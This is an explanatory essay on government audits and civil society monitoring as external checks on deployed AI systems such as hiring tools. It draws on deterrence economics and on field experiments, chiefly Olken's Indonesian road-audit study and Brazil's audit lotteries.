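# Government audits and civil society monitoring as checks on AI systems in use

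## What the two kinds of check are and how they are meant to work

Oversight of deployed AI systems means checking AI that is already in use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Companies do some of this checking themselves. Outsiders do the rest, and they fall broadly into two groups, governments and civil society organizations.

A government audit is an examination that a public authority carries out, or orders and supervises. It is backed by legal power to demand records and may lead to penalties. Civil society monitoring is checking by people outside both the state and the company under scrutiny: journalists, academics, campaign groups, users, and the communities a system affects. They can ask questions, run tests, publish findings and make complaints, but they usually have no power to compel anyone. Development economists call it grassroots monitoring when the checkers are the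 ordinary people a project or service is meant to benefit, such as villagers who monitor the building of their own road.

Government auditors and civil society groups often have to deal with both the developer, which builds the AI system, and the deployer, such as an employer or a welfare office, which uses it on people. The developer may hold the technical records while the harm happens at the deployer, and each may know little about the other's work.

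Some arrangements mix the two kinds of check. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about that audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The city requires the audit, but private auditors carry it out. They must not have an employment relationship with the employer or a direct financial interest in the tool, according to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*. This is called a third-party audit because the auditor is neither the company audited nor its customer, though the company may still choose and pay the auditor. Lawmakers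 can also mix the two kinds of check by requiring a company to open its data or systems to academic researchers, who then have the state's power to demand records behind them but cannot impose fines.

Miranda Bogen started an AI governance lab at a civil society organisation partly because people kept asking what an audit was. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) explains that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (probing a system on purpose to find its faults) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. Her team sorted hundreds of these efforts by scope and independence. Scope ranges from open-ended exploration to the measurement of a single number, and independence ranges from developers examining their own work to outsiders with no contract and a somewhat adversarial posture. She rates the New York audits as medium to high in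 independence and very narrow in scope. They help compare employers but are poor at finding a form of discrimination that nobody had thought to measure. Auditors with no tie to a company may also never get the technical details or usage logs they need.

### The harms at issue

Much depends on who can see the harm. A person whose welfare payment stops for no good reason, or who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot, can often tell that something has gone wrong and knows where to complain.

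A rejected job applicant is in a worse position, because a single rejection is ordinary and any bias in an AI hiring tool shows only when someone compares the results of many applicants. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain.

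The usual measure for that comparison is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Raghavan and Kim, writing in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, give the example of a procedure that selects 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or about 0.74. This is below the warning line of four-fifths, or 0.8, set by federal guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). New York's rule, whose text appears in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, requires the auditor to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each category of candidate.

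A low ratio can come from a small difference in pass rates. A tool that passes 2 percent of one group and 3 percent of another has a ratio of 0.67, lower than in the example above, although the gap is one percentage point. A ratio near 1 also doesn't show that the tool measures anything the job requires, which Burrows considers the question to ask about any screening device. The official standing of the 0.8 line is also in doubt. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's published agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines, according to the EEOC's own summary.

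Other harms, or problems that could lead to them, stay inside a company, such as a bad test result that the developer never published or a fault that engineers reported but managers didn't fix. Users can't notice these, and outside statistics won't reliably reveal them. To find them, someone has to get access to the company's records or persuade an insider to talk.

These differences affect who should do the checking. The reasoning in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) applies well to AI, though the paper is not about AI. When victims know who injured them, the law can leave enforcement largely to private lawsuits, because the victims have the information and a motive to use it. There is a case for public enforcement when victims cannot easily tell who injured them. Paying private parties rewards for finding the culprits is also possible, but too many of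 them may chase the same reward, and none can capture the full benefit of building something expensive and widely useful, such as a fingerprint database. A dataset of hiring outcomes from many employers looks like the same sort of asset.

### From inspection to penalty

A check changes behaviour only if someone selects the case for examination, the examiner detects the harm and proves it to whatever standard a court, a regulator or the public demands, and someone then imposes a consequence. If any of these steps fails, the work on the others is largely wasted.

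Economists turn this into a condition for deterrence. Let *a* be the chance of inspection, *d* the chance that an inspection detects the misconduct, *s* the chance that punishment follows detection, *F* the size of the penalty, and *G* the gain from misbehaving. Someone who simply weighs expected gain against expected loss will behave when

*a* × *d* × *s* × *F* > *G*.

*s* reflects both the difficulty of proof and any reluctance to punish. *F* can be a fine, but it can also be the loss of a contract or of customers, so a newspaper with no legal powers can still be a deterrent.

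The idea descends from Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, though their model has a single probability of detection, *p*, where the condition above has three separate chances. They were interested in officials who take bribes. As Olken sets out in *Corruption Lecture*, an official earns a wage *w*, could earn *v* elsewhere, and receives the offer of a bribe *b*. With probability *p* the bribe comes to light and the official drops to *v*; otherwise the official keeps both wage and bribe. The official is indifferent between honesty and corruption when

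*w* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*), which rearranges to *w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The penalty here is the loss of a well-paid job. To deter a bribe, the job has to pay more than the alternative by the amount of the bribe if the chance of detection is one in two, and by nine times the bribe if it is one in ten. In Polinsky and Shavell's general version, a person commits a harmful act only if the gain exceeds the probability of detection times the fine.

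Frequent inspection can fail to deter employers because *p* also depends on how often inspectors detect a violation and enforce a penalty. Suppose an employer saves $1 million by keeping a biased screening tool, and the penalty is $5 million. Inspectors visit 4 percent of employers, detect the bias in 30 percent of the cases they examine, and enforce a penalty in 20 percent of the cases they detect. The expected penalty is 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.2 × $5 million, or $12,000. If inspectors visited every employer, the expected penalty would rise to $300,000, and the employer would still come out $700,000 ahead. Better inspectors, who detect 80 percent of cases and enforce a penalty in half of those, could visit only 60 percent of employers and produce an expected penalty of $1.2 million, more than the employer saves.

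A legislature could instead raise the penalty. With every employer inspected but detection and punishment still weak, *F* would have to exceed about $16.7 million. Polinsky and Shavell show that this approach is limited because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, so small offenders remain underdeterred. They also note that a larger *F* may lower *s* and *d*, since juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is very heavy, and offenders facing it may work harder at hiding. However, people who dislike risk can be deterred by a smaller penalty than the simple condition implies.

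### Police patrols and fire alarms

So far the inspector has decided where to look. The best-known account of the alternative is *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which describes two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. "Police patrol" oversight is centralised, active and direct. Officials read documents, commission studies, make field visits and hold hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. Under "fire alarm" oversight, Congress enables citizens and interest groups to monitor the agencies by giving them access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together.

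Legislators prefer alarms, according to Magazinnik's summary in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, because interest groups bear the cost and legislators need to look only at the matters their constituents care about. Congress may therefore have its agencies under control even if it rarely goes on patrol, since the mere prospect of an alarm can keep officials in line.

Government audits roughly correspond to patrols and civil society monitoring to alarms, but there are exceptions. A labour agency that opens a file only when a worker complains is relying on alarms, and a newspaper that tests the same chatbots every month is patrolling. Alarms also have to be set up, by giving groups access to information and standing in court. A campaign group without these can protest, but no official has to respond.

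A patrol directly raises *a* in the deterrence condition, at public expense, whereas with an alarm *a* depends on someone noticing the harm. An alarm can work very well for a wrongly stopped payment, but hardly at all for a bias visible only across thousands of applications, unless someone has collected the data.

An overseer who relies on alarms must also decide whom to believe. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, compare the ways an overseer can learn what an agency is doing. Direct monitoring takes time and effort, which defeats part of the purpose of delegating. The agency can report on itself, but its staff, who know the most, may be reluctant to share what they know. An informed third party saves the overseer the work of monitoring but may distort the truth to suit its own interests. Bawn (1994), commenting on their model in *Bureaucratic Accountability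 for Regulatory Decisions*, argues that such a party can be credible if it has taken an action that required some sacrifice, if it stands to lose its reputation by lying, or if its preferences are known to match the overseer's.

Even sincere complainants give a one-sided picture. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare them to students, who protest about an unexpectedly low grade but never about an unexpectedly high one. People whom a hiring tool wrongly favours will not complain either. A complainant with extreme views may also raise alarms over minor problems until the overseer stops listening. In their own analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that alarms from a politician's challengers can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the politician can dismiss them as fake. An outside test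 of an AI system can be dismissed in the same way if nobody else can rerun it.

### The case for each check, and what can go wrong

The argument for government audits is that officials can demand records a company would rather withhold, look for harms that no victim has noticed, and punish what they find. But auditors have incentives too. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, points out that if the higher official is corruptible, more inspection of the lower one may just move money from one official to the other without reducing corruption. Even without bribery, a distant civil servant may not care much how a project turns out. A regulator may also come to serve the industry it regulates, which is called regulatory capture and can happen without anybody breaking the law.

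The people a project or system affects may have better incentives to monitor it than an official in the capital, because villagers will drive on the road and applicants want the job. They also see things that an occasional visitor would miss. But they face a free-rider problem, in which each person leaves the monitoring to others because everyone shares the benefits and only the person monitoring does the work. In a village of 2,500 adults, someone who gives up a day's pay to expose a theft receives, on average, 1/2,500 of what the village recovers. The problem is worse for rejected job applicants, who mostly do not know who the other rejected applicants are.

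Grassroots monitoring can also suffer from elite capture, in which powerful insiders steer the process so that it reaches or favours their own supporters. For example, if most people at a complaints meeting are the mayor's friends, they are unlikely to complain about the mayor. A government that uses both checks may not get the full benefit of each, because people may stop monitoring when they know an official audit is coming. Economists call this effect crowding out.

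Olken regarded the size of each weakness in practice as an empirical question and tested both kinds of check in a randomised experiment on road projects in 608 Indonesian villages.

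## The Indonesian road experiment that compared the two

The roads were part of the Kecamatan Development Project (KDP), an Indonesian government programme that used a World Bank loan to pay for small public works in about 15,000 villages a year. A typical village received around $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget. By far the most common project was covering a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, because dirt roads on Java are usually impassable in the rainy season. Each village elected an implementation team, which bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road without contractors.

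This left the team with two fairly easy ways to steal. It could get a supplier to list more rock on the receipt than the trucks had delivered, and take a share of the extra payment. It could also ask villagers to work for nothing, as Javanese villagers often do on public works, and then bill the project for their wages.

KDP already had weak versions of both kinds of check. The team received its money in three instalments, and before the second and third it had to explain its spending to an open village meeting and win approval. Only 30 to 50 people usually came, most of them from the village elite. BPKP, the government's development audit agency, audited about 4 percent of projects. Olken strengthened one or both checks in villages chosen by lottery and left the others as they were.

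### Audits, invitations and comment forms

In 283 of the 608 villages, people at the planning meeting learned that BPKP was certain to audit their project. The announcement came after the village had settled the road's design and budget but before anyone had bought materials, so it could affect how honestly the team built the road but not the choice of road. To show that the threat was real, auditors visited one village in each of the chosen subdistricts during construction. They audited all 283 villages once the roads were finished and read out their findings at open village meetings. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The more likely consequences were public embarrassment, having to return the money, and losing future KDP projects.

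Olken assigned the audits by subdistrict, a unit of 10 to 20 villages, because officials within a subdistrict talk to each other. A team that knew auditors were coming to the next village might have behaved as if they were coming to its own.

The other treatments concerned the accountability meetings, and Olken assigned these village by village. Anyone may attend such a meeting, but Javanese villagers think it quite rude to come uninvited, and the village head, who normally writes the invitations, can leave out likely critics. In 199 villages, Olken's team therefore sent 300 or 500 invitations before each of the three meetings, enough for about half the households. In another 202 villages, the invitations came with an anonymous form on which villagers could rate the prices paid, the handling of the money and the quality of the construction, and add other comments. Villagers returned the forms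 to a sealed box, and a member of the research team read a summary aloud at the meeting.

A further lottery decided who delivered the papers. In some villages schoolchildren took them home, and in others neighbourhood heads, who have ties to the village government, handed them out.

Because the audit lottery was independent of the others, the villages fell into six groups of similar size. One group of 114 villages got nothing new. Two groups, totaling 190 villages, got both an audit and invitations, one with the forms and one without.

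### How engineers measured the theft

A village team had to account for every rupiah it received, so it had to hide any stolen money by reporting that the road cost more than it really did. Olken calls the difference between the reported cost and the real cost missing expenditures. The reported cost was in the team's accounts, but the real cost took far more work to establish.

After each road was finished, engineers dug ten holes in it at random spots, each 40 centimetres square. They measured the sand, rock and gravel in the holes and used the results to estimate the amounts in the whole road. Surveyors gathered three to five prices for each material from suppliers, truck drivers, quarry workers and recent buyers outside the village, and did not mention KDP until the end of the interview. Workers reported their pay and which jobs villagers had done for free. Nobody had told the villages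 that engineers would come, so the teams had no reason to prepare.

Some material always goes missing without any theft, because sand blows off trucks and an engineer can't scoop every stone out of a hole. To estimate this loss, Olken built four 60-metre test roads. His team measured the materials on the trucks, and engineers later measured the finished roads in the usual way. The trucks had delivered 1.75 times as much gravel as the engineers found, 1.2 times as much rock, and the same amount of sand. The gravel and sand figures probably differed because gravel slipped down between the rocks and the engineers counted it as sand. Treating the two as one material lowers the average share missing from 24 to 22 percent and doesn't otherwise change the results.

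The measure itself is a difference of logarithms:

missing expenditures = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated actual cost).

If a village reports $8,000 and the engineers estimate $6,400, the result is 0.22, which Olken treats as roughly 22 percent. (As a share of the reported money, the gap is exactly 20 percent.) Using logarithms means that if the engineers underestimate every road by the same proportion, every village's figure rises by the same amount, and the error cancels out when Olken compares groups of villages. The differences between groups are therefore more reliable than the 24 percent average, which depends on the test roads having captured normal losses correctly.

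Olken had to leave out about 12 percent of the villages, some because they had covered their road with asphalt and refused to let the engineers break it. Whether a village was left out was unrelated to the treatment it had received.

### What the audits changed

In the villages without the new audits, 27.7 percent of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in the audited villages. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 17 points.

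Olken also made two stricter comparisons. Some of the twelve engineering teams that measured the roads may have been more generous than others, so one comparison is only between villages measured by the same team. The other is only between villages in the same stratum, a set of subdistricts from the same district with the same number of years in KDP. He made each comparison for the road alone and for the road with its attached small works, such as culverts and retaining walls. The table gives the estimated change in missing expenditures in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

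| Comparison | Road only (477 villages) | Road and attached works (538 villages) |
|---|---|---|
| All villages | −8.5 (4.4) | −9.1 (4.3) |
| Same engineering team | −7.6 (3.6) | −8.6 (3.7) |
| Same stratum | −4.8 (3.1) | −9.0 (3.4) |

The estimate of 4.8 points is lower than the others, and chance could easily have produced it even if audits had no effect. Olken attributes it to lost data. He had drawn the audit lottery before he knew which villages would build roads. Some subdistricts then built none and some measurements failed, which left 13 of the 50 strata with only audited or only unaudited villages, so a comparison within strata could not use them. When he dropped the same 13 strata and went back to the simple method, he got a similarly small effect, so the change of method did not cause the drop. The low estimate still matters, because the effect of audits on the road alone evidently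 depends a good deal on which villages are in the sample. The estimates that include the attached works lose fewer villages and stay close to nine points throughout. Olken settles on a reduction of about eight points, which seems fair.

Nearly all the theft came from overstating quantities. Teams reported prices accurately, presumably because anyone can look up the price of gravel, but claimed more gravel than they had put in the road. The audits reduced this overclaiming.

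A better-built road could also mean that villages facing an audit had picked more competent builders. Olken checked this by looking at aspects of quality that cost little, such as how compact the road was and whether the rocks were the right shape. A more skilled team should have improved these too, but they did not improve. He also compared actual spending with the budget each village had set before the lottery. Actual spending appeared to rise in audited villages while reported spending stayed about the same. This suggests that the teams did more than tidy up their accounts, though the result is not statistically significant.

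The improvement came from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first visit.

Olken cautions that this was a single round. If BPKP audited every village every year, officials and auditors would get to know each other, and bribery might become easier. He suggests rotating the auditors, or auditing less often with heavier penalties.

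### Why a fifth of the money still went missing

Every team in the audit group knew that auditors were coming, but almost 20 percent of the money still disappeared. In terms of the deterrence condition set out earlier, the chance of inspection (*a*) had risen from 0.04 to 1, but the chances of detection (*d*) and punishment (*s*) were still low.

BPKP had a reputation for corruption, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary of the study by a research network that specialises in field experiments. Olken could test whether its auditors reported honestly, because his engineers had filled in the same checklist and the two groups had not shared their answers. Their scores agreed reasonably well. Villages whose paperwork scored one standard deviation better with the auditors also had 5.5 points less money missing, but the auditors' scores for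 the physical condition of the road had no clear relation to the missing money. So the auditors were not simply selling good reports, and they learned more about theft from the paperwork than from the road.

The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages, but their findings were hard to use because most were breaches of procedure. Half of the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, 38 percent had not followed the rules for tendering, and 17 percent lacked some receipts. In one case there was no receipt for 300 sacks of cement. Someone may have stolen the cement or just lost the receipt, and no court could convict on that evidence. The engineers' core samples would have been much better evidence, but digging ten holes in every road was part of Olken's research, not of a government audit.

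Since prosecution was unlikely, much of the threat came from voters. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken found that the audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. His estimates imply that only about 6 percent of spending was missing under an audit in these villages. The lottery did not set election dates, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is what one would expect if the size of the penalty matters.

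### Jobs for relatives, and the cost of the audits

The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. In a household survey, Olken found that relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have had paid work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones, and relatives of the head of the project were 14 percentage points more likely. These are large effects, since only 30 percent of households had such work.

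Officials who could no longer pad the receipts may have switched to favouring relatives in hiring, which the audit didn't cover. A more innocent explanation is that teams worried about auditors wanted reliable workers and trusted their own families. Olken reasons that such teams should also have hired more people with wide social connections, who would have been almost as easy to hold to their word, but they did not do so significantly. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He regards the evidence for favouritism as only suggestive.

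Even so, the audits seem to have been worth the money. Each one cost $335, or $366 including the value of villagers' time at the extra meetings, and reduced theft by an estimated $468 per village.

Olken's fuller calculation also counts the economic harm done by raising taxes to pay for the audit, which brings the cost to $500 per village. Villagers gained $1,213, nearly all of it from a road that would last longer. Officials lost the $468 they would otherwise have stolen, which Olken counts as a loss because officials are members of society too. The net gain is $1,213 − $468 − $500 = $245 per village.

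The $1,213 depends on rough assumptions about roads. A World Bank evaluation had estimated that KDP roads bring yearly benefits worth a third of their cost, and that a good road lasts ten years and a poor one five. Engineers told Olken, in effect, that stealing half the materials turns a good road into a poor one. He calculated from this that each dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in future benefits. The simpler comparison, $468 against $335, doesn't depend on these assumptions and also favours the audits.

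Fewer audits might have been better value. The cost rises in proportion to the number of audits, but teams might behave nearly as well if they faced a 25 or 50 percent chance of inspection. Olken raises this possibility but tested only 4 and 100 percent.

### What the villagers' meetings changed

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or 40 percent. Nearly all the newcomers were ordinary villagers, whose number rose from 16 to 29. Where villagers received comment forms, they returned about 140 completed forms per meeting.

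The discussions and decisions at the meetings changed much less than attendance did. On average, fewer than one additional person spoke. The chance that a meeting discussed a problem related to corruption rose by 2.7 percentage points. Serious action, such as replacing a supplier, demanding money back or asking for an outside audit, occurred at only 3 percent of meetings overall. Invitations alone did not change that rate, while invitations with comment forms raised it by 1.5 percentage points.

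Meetings with forms were no more likely to discuss corruption than meetings with invitations alone, but they were more likely to do something about it. Olken had expected anonymity to bring hidden problems into the open, but the forms seem to have worked differently. He thinks someone important enough not to fear retaliation would raise the complaint, and the other villagers, having just heard a summary of their neighbours' views, were readier to take that person's side.

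None of this had much effect on the total amount stolen. The estimated reductions in missing expenditures range from 1.5 to 3 percentage points across both schemes, and all of them could be due to chance. Olken shows that even if every additional serious action had ended all theft in its village, the average would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The meetings could have had a larger effect only if officials stole less for fear of them, and there is little sign that officials did.

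The small average combines different results for wages and materials. Invitations reduced missing wages by an estimated 14 to 22 points, depending on the method. The standard errors are 9 or 10 points, and only one of the three estimates is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though all three show a reduction. For materials, the estimated change was about zero. Materials made up 68 percent of reported spending on the road and unskilled labour only 20 percent, so even a large fall in wage theft barely changed the total.

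### Did villagers lack a reason to act, or the information?

Olken attributes the difference to the free-rider problem. When a team bills the project for work that villagers did for free, the obvious remedy is to pay those villagers, so each of them has a personal reason to come to the meeting and complain. The whole village shares the loss when a team steals gravel, so nobody has a comparable reason to complain.

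But villagers might also have focused on wage theft because it is easier to see. Workers know what they were paid, but hardly anyone can tell how much gravel is under the road's surface.

Olken has two pieces of evidence against this. In related work, he asked villagers how corrupt they thought their road project was and compared their answers with the engineers' figures. Villagers suspected more corruption where the project had overpaid for materials, but their suspicions were almost unrelated to missing wages. If anything, they knew more about materials than about wages. He also found that invitations did less to protect wages where more workers came from outside the village and so could not attend the meetings, which fits the idea that workers came to defend their own pay. He calls this second finding speculative because the teams had chosen whom to hire, and villages that used outsiders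 may have differed in other ways.

The evidence for free-riding is less decisive than it looks. Overpricing was rare. Materials went missing through inflated quantities, and villagers' suspicions about quantities were no more accurate than their suspicions about wages. The survey therefore shows that villagers did not start out knowing more about wage theft, but not that they knew about the missing gravel. The meeting itself may also have made wage theft easier to detect. An unpaid worker could recognise it on hearing that the accounts listed a wage for him, whereas nobody could tell from the accounts how thick the gravel was. The finding about outside workers fits both explanations, because absent workers could neither claim the money nor recognise the false entry. Free-riding is still a good explanation of the result, but ease of detection probably played some part.

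### Who handed out the forms

The comment forms reduced theft in the villages where schoolchildren took them home. Missing expenditures on the road fell there by 5 to 9 points, depending on the method. There was no reduction in the villages where neighbourhood heads handed out the forms, as the estimates were all slightly above zero.

The returned forms suggest why. Olken converted the villagers' ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best. The average was 0.39 for forms sent out through schools and 0.43 for forms sent out through neighbourhood heads, even though more money was missing in the second set of villages. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who were likely to rate the project kindly. This is a very mild form of elite capture. Nobody had to threaten a villager or open the sealed box, and anyone who counted the forms would have thought the scheme was inclusive.

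The statistical evidence is decent but not strong. Only one of Olken's six estimates for the school-distributed forms is significant at the 5 percent level, though two others come close. The difference between the two delivery methods is clearer in some estimates than in others. For invitations without forms, the delivery method made no detectable difference to theft. The most convincing evidence is that the ratings and the engineers' measurements, which are unrelated, both suggest the same explanation.

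Olken adds that even his control villages had open meetings and a complaints office, which is more than most government projects in poor countries have. His experiment therefore measured the effect of adding participation to a scheme that already had some. Introducing participation where there was none might have a larger effect.

### Did the audits weaken the villagers' monitoring?

Olken's estimates of the effect of participation are averages over all the villages, nearly half of which also expected an audit. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption: Can Top-down Monitoring Crowd-Out Grassroots Participation?*, reanalyzed his data and separated the villages that expected an audit from those that did not. *Economic Development and Cultural Change* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025, according to Georgia Tech's page on the lead author, *Robert M. Gonzalez*.

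They pooled the villages that received only invitations with those that also received forms, then divided them by delivery method. In the 2020 working paper, the average percentages missing from the road budget were as follows.

| | No invitations | Invitations through schools | Invitations through neighbourhood heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 30.3 | 21.2 | 30.5 |
| Audit | 19.2 | 20.1 | 18.2 |

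In unaudited villages (top row), invitations delivered through schools are associated with a drop of 9 points, most of what an audit achieved. In audited villages (bottom row), they make no difference. Gonzalez and colleagues also compared villages within the same subdistrict, and villages that the same engineers had measured. The drop in unaudited villages was 8.3 points (standard error 3.9) in the first comparison and 9.5 points in the second. In audited villages, chance could easily explain the effect in both comparisons.

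Their explanation is crowding out, and they set it out in a small model. A villager goes to the meeting if

λ + Δφ × ξ ≥ *c*,

where *c* is the cost of going, λ is the satisfaction of doing one's part, ξ is what an honestly built road is worth to the villager, and Δφ is how much one more participant raises the chance of getting it. Suppose that the evening costs a villager the equivalent of $1, taking part is worth 50 cents in satisfaction, and a good road is worth $20. The villager will go if attending raises the chance of a good road by at least 2.5 percentage points. If auditors are coming anyway, attending may raise it by only one point, and the villager stays at home.

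The records of the meetings partly support this. Invitations brought in 13 more ordinary villagers per meeting in unaudited villages and 10.5 more in audited ones, a gap that could be due to chance. They increased the number of problems raised and the serious action taken only in unaudited villages, and the difference between the two groups is statistically significant for serious action. Gonzalez and colleagues also write in their abstract that people in audited villages were significantly less likely to voice problems related to corruption, but their main estimates do not support this. Invitations raised the chance that a meeting discussed such problems by 2.7 percentage points without an audit and 2.6 with one.

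The pattern in the table could also come from the officials, who decide how much to steal. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that it must come from villagers reacting to the audits, because the audits were the same whether or not a village had invitations. But each check may have deterred officials from the same easy thefts, so adding the second prevented little more. The audits' effect was also smaller where there were invitations. Audits cut missing expenditures by 11 points in villages without invitations and by only 1 point in villages where invitations had gone through schools, yet nobody would conclude that the invitations had made the auditors less diligent. If the two checks overlapped in this way, that would still be a reason not to pay for both in the same village, but it would not mean that one had damaged the other.

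It is also uncertain how much of the pattern is real. Lotteries decided which villages got audits, which got invitations and how the invitations arrived, so the groups in the table should otherwise differ only by chance. But Gonzalez and colleagues chose this comparison years after the experiment, and it rests on groups of very roughly 80 villages. The difference in effect between audited and unaudited villages is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and only in one version of the analysis. It is not significant when they compare villages by engineering team or include the culverts and other attached works. When they include every delivery method, the effect of participation in unaudited villages shrinks to between 4 and 5 points and is no longer significant.

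Experiments that cross two treatments often have this difficulty. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2019), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, calculate that if one treatment changes the effect of another by half, detecting that change takes a sample eight times as large as detecting the effect itself. Olken's 608 villages were only just enough to detect the effect of the audits. When a sample is too small, only large estimates reach significance, so the significant ones tend to be exaggerated.

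Their online appendix also lists Olken's study among those that report each treatment's effect as an average over villages with and without the other treatment, without telling the reader. His finding that participation had little effect applies to a set of villages in which nearly half were about to be audited, an unusual situation that his experiment created, so it is weak evidence about what villagers can do where no audit is coming. The re-analysis gives fair reason to think that they can do more than his average suggests, provided the village government doesn't control the invitations, though the evidence that audits discourage them is weaker.

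Gonzalez and colleagues also describe grassroots monitoring as almost three times as cost-effective as an audit, because they put its net benefit at $714 per village, against Olken's $245 for the audit. They kept all of Olken's estimated benefits and replaced the $500 cost of an audit with the $31 value of villagers' time. The $31 leaves out the cost of printing hundreds of invitations for each of three meetings, delivering them, and collecting and summarising the forms. These costs were probably well below those of an audit, so grassroots monitoring could still have the higher net benefit. A bigger problem is that Olken estimated the benefits for audits, not for invitations. Of the $1,213 that villagers gained from an audit, $1,165 came from putting more material into the road, and wages accounted for only $86. If invitations mainly help workers recover their pay, as Olken's results suggest,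 they would not produce most of that $1,165.

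## What later field experiments found, and what carries over to AI

Olken's experiment covered one round of road building in one country. It left open whether a smaller risk of an audit would also deter theft, and whether the effect would last once officials got used to auditors. Studies of local government in Brazil and Puerto Rico have since examined both questions. Two trials of grassroots monitoring in Ugandan health centres, begun ten years apart, gave citizens detailed information about the service and had very different results.

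### A one-in-four chance of an audit

Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, has used a public lottery since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. Its auditors spend about two weeks in each one checking how the local government used federal money, and the agency publishes what they find.

Litschig and Zamboni (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, report a randomised experiment they designed with the CGU. In May 2009 the CGU drew 120 municipalities by lottery and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later. These mayors faced a 25 percent chance of an audit, while mayors elsewhere faced about a 5 percent chance over the same year.

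The threat had a large effect on procurement, the buying of goods and services. At the usual level of risk, auditors found evidence of corruption, such as a fake tender or a contract steered to a favoured firm, in about 32 percent of purchases. The higher risk reduced this by about 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 25 points. Most of the fall was in purchases where officials could limit who could bid. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the threat made no clear difference there.

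The higher audit risk also made no detectable difference to health clinics or welfare payments. At the usual level of risk, about half of the families auditors interviewed about the clinics said that community health workers came less often than the required once a month, and the share was practically the same where the risk was higher. In Bolsa Família, a national programme of cash payments to poor families, about 14 percent of households received the wrong amount for their income at both levels of risk.

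Litschig and Zamboni attribute the difference to what happens after detection. Brazilian law requires procurement officials to document each step of a purchase, so auditors can often prove a fake tender from the files, and the officials responsible can go to prison. When families accuse a health worker of being absent, the worker can deny it and at worst loses the job. In the deterrence condition, the experiment raised *a* equally for everyone, but *s* and *F* were much higher for procurement. Cheating on welfare payments was fairly uncommon even without extra audits, perhaps because neighbours and programme staff can easily see how many children a family has.

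This is a persuasive account, but the three activities differ in many other ways, and the health estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for missed monthly visits runs from a 21-point fall to a 21-point rise, so an improvement as large as the one in procurement is still possible. Officials may also have moved their corruption to money that the CGU does not audit, or delayed it until the year was over, but Litschig and Zamboni had no data to check this.

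The Brazilian result shows that a 25 percent chance of an audit can be enough for a large reduction, as Olken had suspected, but not whether guaranteed audits would have achieved a larger one. The sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable, because Olken's engineers measured missing gravel, whereas the Brazilian figures count what auditors found in the files.

### What remains after an audit

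Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the same Brazilian lotteries to study what happens after the auditors leave. Their 2018 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* gives the same main figures. By early 2015 the lottery had drawn 272 municipalities more than once. Within each lottery, the researchers compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Because the government chose the municipalities at random, this comparison is nearly as reliable as an experiment run by the researchers themselves.

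Auditors found 7.9 percent fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those that had not. Both groups had the same chance of a future audit, so the figure measures the effect of having been audited, beyond the general threat of an audit. Avis and colleagues estimate that this saved R$355,000 per municipality per year, assuming that the money stolen falls in proportion to the number of corrupt acts.

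Audits seem to have reduced corruption mainly because mayors feared prosecution. In a given year, 2.6 percent of municipalities without an audit saw a police crackdown on corruption or the conviction of a mayor, and an audit raised this by half a percentage point, or about a fifth. Most of the increase was in places with their own judicial district. Avis and colleagues also built a model of how mayors weigh the gains from corruption against lost votes and other penalties. In the model, 94 percent of the reduction comes from legal and reputational consequences and very little from elections. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but a simpler comparison is consistent with it. Mayors in their second term, who could not run again, responded about as much as those in their first, though this estimate is imprecise.

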